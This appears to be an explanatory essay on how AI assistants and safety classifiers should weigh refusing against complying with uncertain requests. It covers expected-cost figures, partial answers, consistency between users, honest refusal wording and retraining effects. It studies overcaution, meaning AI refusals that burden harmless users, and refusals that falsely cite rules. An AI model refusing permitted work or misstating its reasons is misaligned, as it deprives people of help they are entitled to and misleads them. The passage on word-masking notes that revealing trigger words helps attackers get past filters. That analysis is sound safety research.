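The argument for refusing whenever a verdict is unsettled is good where harm would be severe and irreversible. Attackers also look for requests that training didn't cover, so harm may be more likely among unfamiliar requests than among ordinary ones. The argument for complying by default is that most unusual requests are still harmless, and refusals burden people who did nothing wrong.

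The two positions disagree mainly about how common and how serious the harm is. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and missing one is as bad as ten false alarms. At the error rates Hu reports, Gemma-2-9B's mistakes would be as bad as 0.28 false alarms per request and OLMo-2-7B's as bad as 0.15, even though OLMo misses over half of the harmful items. The figure for allowing everything would be only 0.10. If a miss is instead as bad as a hundred false alarms, the figures are 1.00 for allowing everything, 0.64 for OLMo and 0.34 for Gemma. A sensible developer would therefore set different defaults for different harms, such as refusing unsettled questions about nerve agents and complying with unsettled requests for help with family letters.

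Training can also change how often an assistant refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found fewer false refusals in models trained only on explanations of why a request is harmful than in models also trained on refusal statements, for safety datasets of 256 to 2,048 examples. But fewer false refusals may come with more compliance with harmful requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, longer training often led to both.

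Partial answers are often better than either default. Suppose a partial answer allows a fifth of the harm and costs a harmless user 0.3. Its expected cost is then

$$2p + 0.3\,(1-p)$$

At p = 0.20 this comes to 0.64, which is better than refusing the request, allowing it, or escalating it to a reviewer who is wrong 13% of the time. A perfectly reliable question would still be better. For the folder, the agent could remove duplicates and sort the drafts, leave everyone's access unchanged, and list the eleven names for the user to decide. For the letters, the assistant could help the sister write in her own voice about what their mother used to say. This would avoid misleading the brother, but the sister might reasonably feel it isn't what she asked for.

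A partial answer works only when the harmful part can be separated from the rest. A model can give general safety advice about a chemical without giving a recipe for it, but it cannot partly answer a yes-or-no question about whether a certain dose would kill someone.

### Consistency between users

A harm classifier with fixed weights treats identical requests alike, but an assistant might not, because it samples its replies. If an assistant refuses a request 60% of the time, two users who send it will get the same verdict only 52% of the time. Taking the majority of five replies raises this only to 57%. Choosing one verdict for the request and reusing it would work better, as long as the developer reviews it.

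Koshy and colleagues note that uneven enforcement makes people feel singled out and makes a community's rules harder to learn. But two users can fairly get different verdicts on the same words if they answer a clarifying question differently. For example, a sister whose adult brother asked for the letters is in a different position from one whose nine-year-old brother would believe them.

If different companies' models make the same mistakes, then when one assistant wrongly refuses someone, the others may too. Each company would be treating its own users consistently, but that person would have no other assistant to turn to.

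### What a refusal can truthfully say

A refusal should not cite a rule that doesn't settle the case. If an assistant tells the sister that its policy forbids the letters, that is false if the policy forbids only deceptive impersonation and nobody has decided whether the letters are deceptive. It could truthfully say that it won't write letters a child might believe are from his mother, and that it would help if the brother knows who wrote them. This gives her a reason she can dispute and tells her what would change the outcome.

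Such a reason may still not have caused the refusal. In the running example, the models refused because they had generalised from scam messages, and an assistant's explanation could mention the brother's feelings even if they had not affected the verdict. Developers can get closer to the cause by testing which changes to a request alter the verdict. Lek and colleagues' method masks words in turn and measures how much each one raises the score. For the request "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world", it replaced the words that had triggered the flag, giving "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". The new request passes but asks for something different. Telling users exactly which words triggered a refusal would also help attackers avoid them.

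Telling a refused user that another training run might have allowed her request would be truthful, but it gives her little to act on. It would help her more to know whether a person reviewed the decision, how to appeal, and what information would change it. The evidence that different training runs can lead to different verdicts is more useful to whoever hears the appeal, because it's a good reason not to defer to the original verdict.

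### Turning a judged case into a training example

Once people have judged a case, ideally without seeing the system's verdict, the developer can add it to the training data. This usually settles the verdict on that case, and it also moves the verdicts on others. For a classifier with a single layer of weights, one training step on a case x with label y changes the total behind the score of another case x′ by

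$$\eta\,(y - s(x))\;\psi(x)^\top \psi(x')$$

where η is the step size, ψ gives the model's internal numbers, and the small effect of the constant b is left out. The change is larger the more the two cases resemble each other in those numbers. In the two-weight classifier, labelling the nurse's request harmless leaves the poisoner's total unchanged, because the product of their features is zero, but it makes the classifier flag the ex-husband, whose features are the opposite of hers.

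Retraining can also make the classifier block legitimate requests. Suppose training on the folder action, labelled "flag", raises its total by 2. A user then asks the agent to remove a contractor whose job has ended, a request the classifier used to pass with a total of −1.5. If the two actions have a similarity of 0.9, where 1 means identical, the request's total rises by 1.8 to 0.3, and the classifier blocks it. Adding the request to the training data as a harmless example would help prevent this. The developer should also compare verdicts on a large collection of unlabelled cases before and after retraining, and have people review the ones that changed.

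If reviewers remain divided, a single label hides their disagreement, so the developer could instead train on the share who object. If three in ten reviewers object to the letters, a label of 0.3 trains the score towards 0.3, which falls in the range where asking is the best choice in the example above. This treats the share of objectors as a probability of harm, which it isn't, but the score then reflects the disagreement.

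Reviewed cases are biased training examples if they come only from escalation. A classifier that confidently flags every nurse's question about paracetamol never sends those questions to a reviewer, so nobody labels them and retraining doesn't correct the mistake. A developer can reduce this problem by also reviewing a random sample of confident verdicts. If nurses ask 1,000 such questions a month, checking one verdict in 200 would send about five of them to a reviewer.
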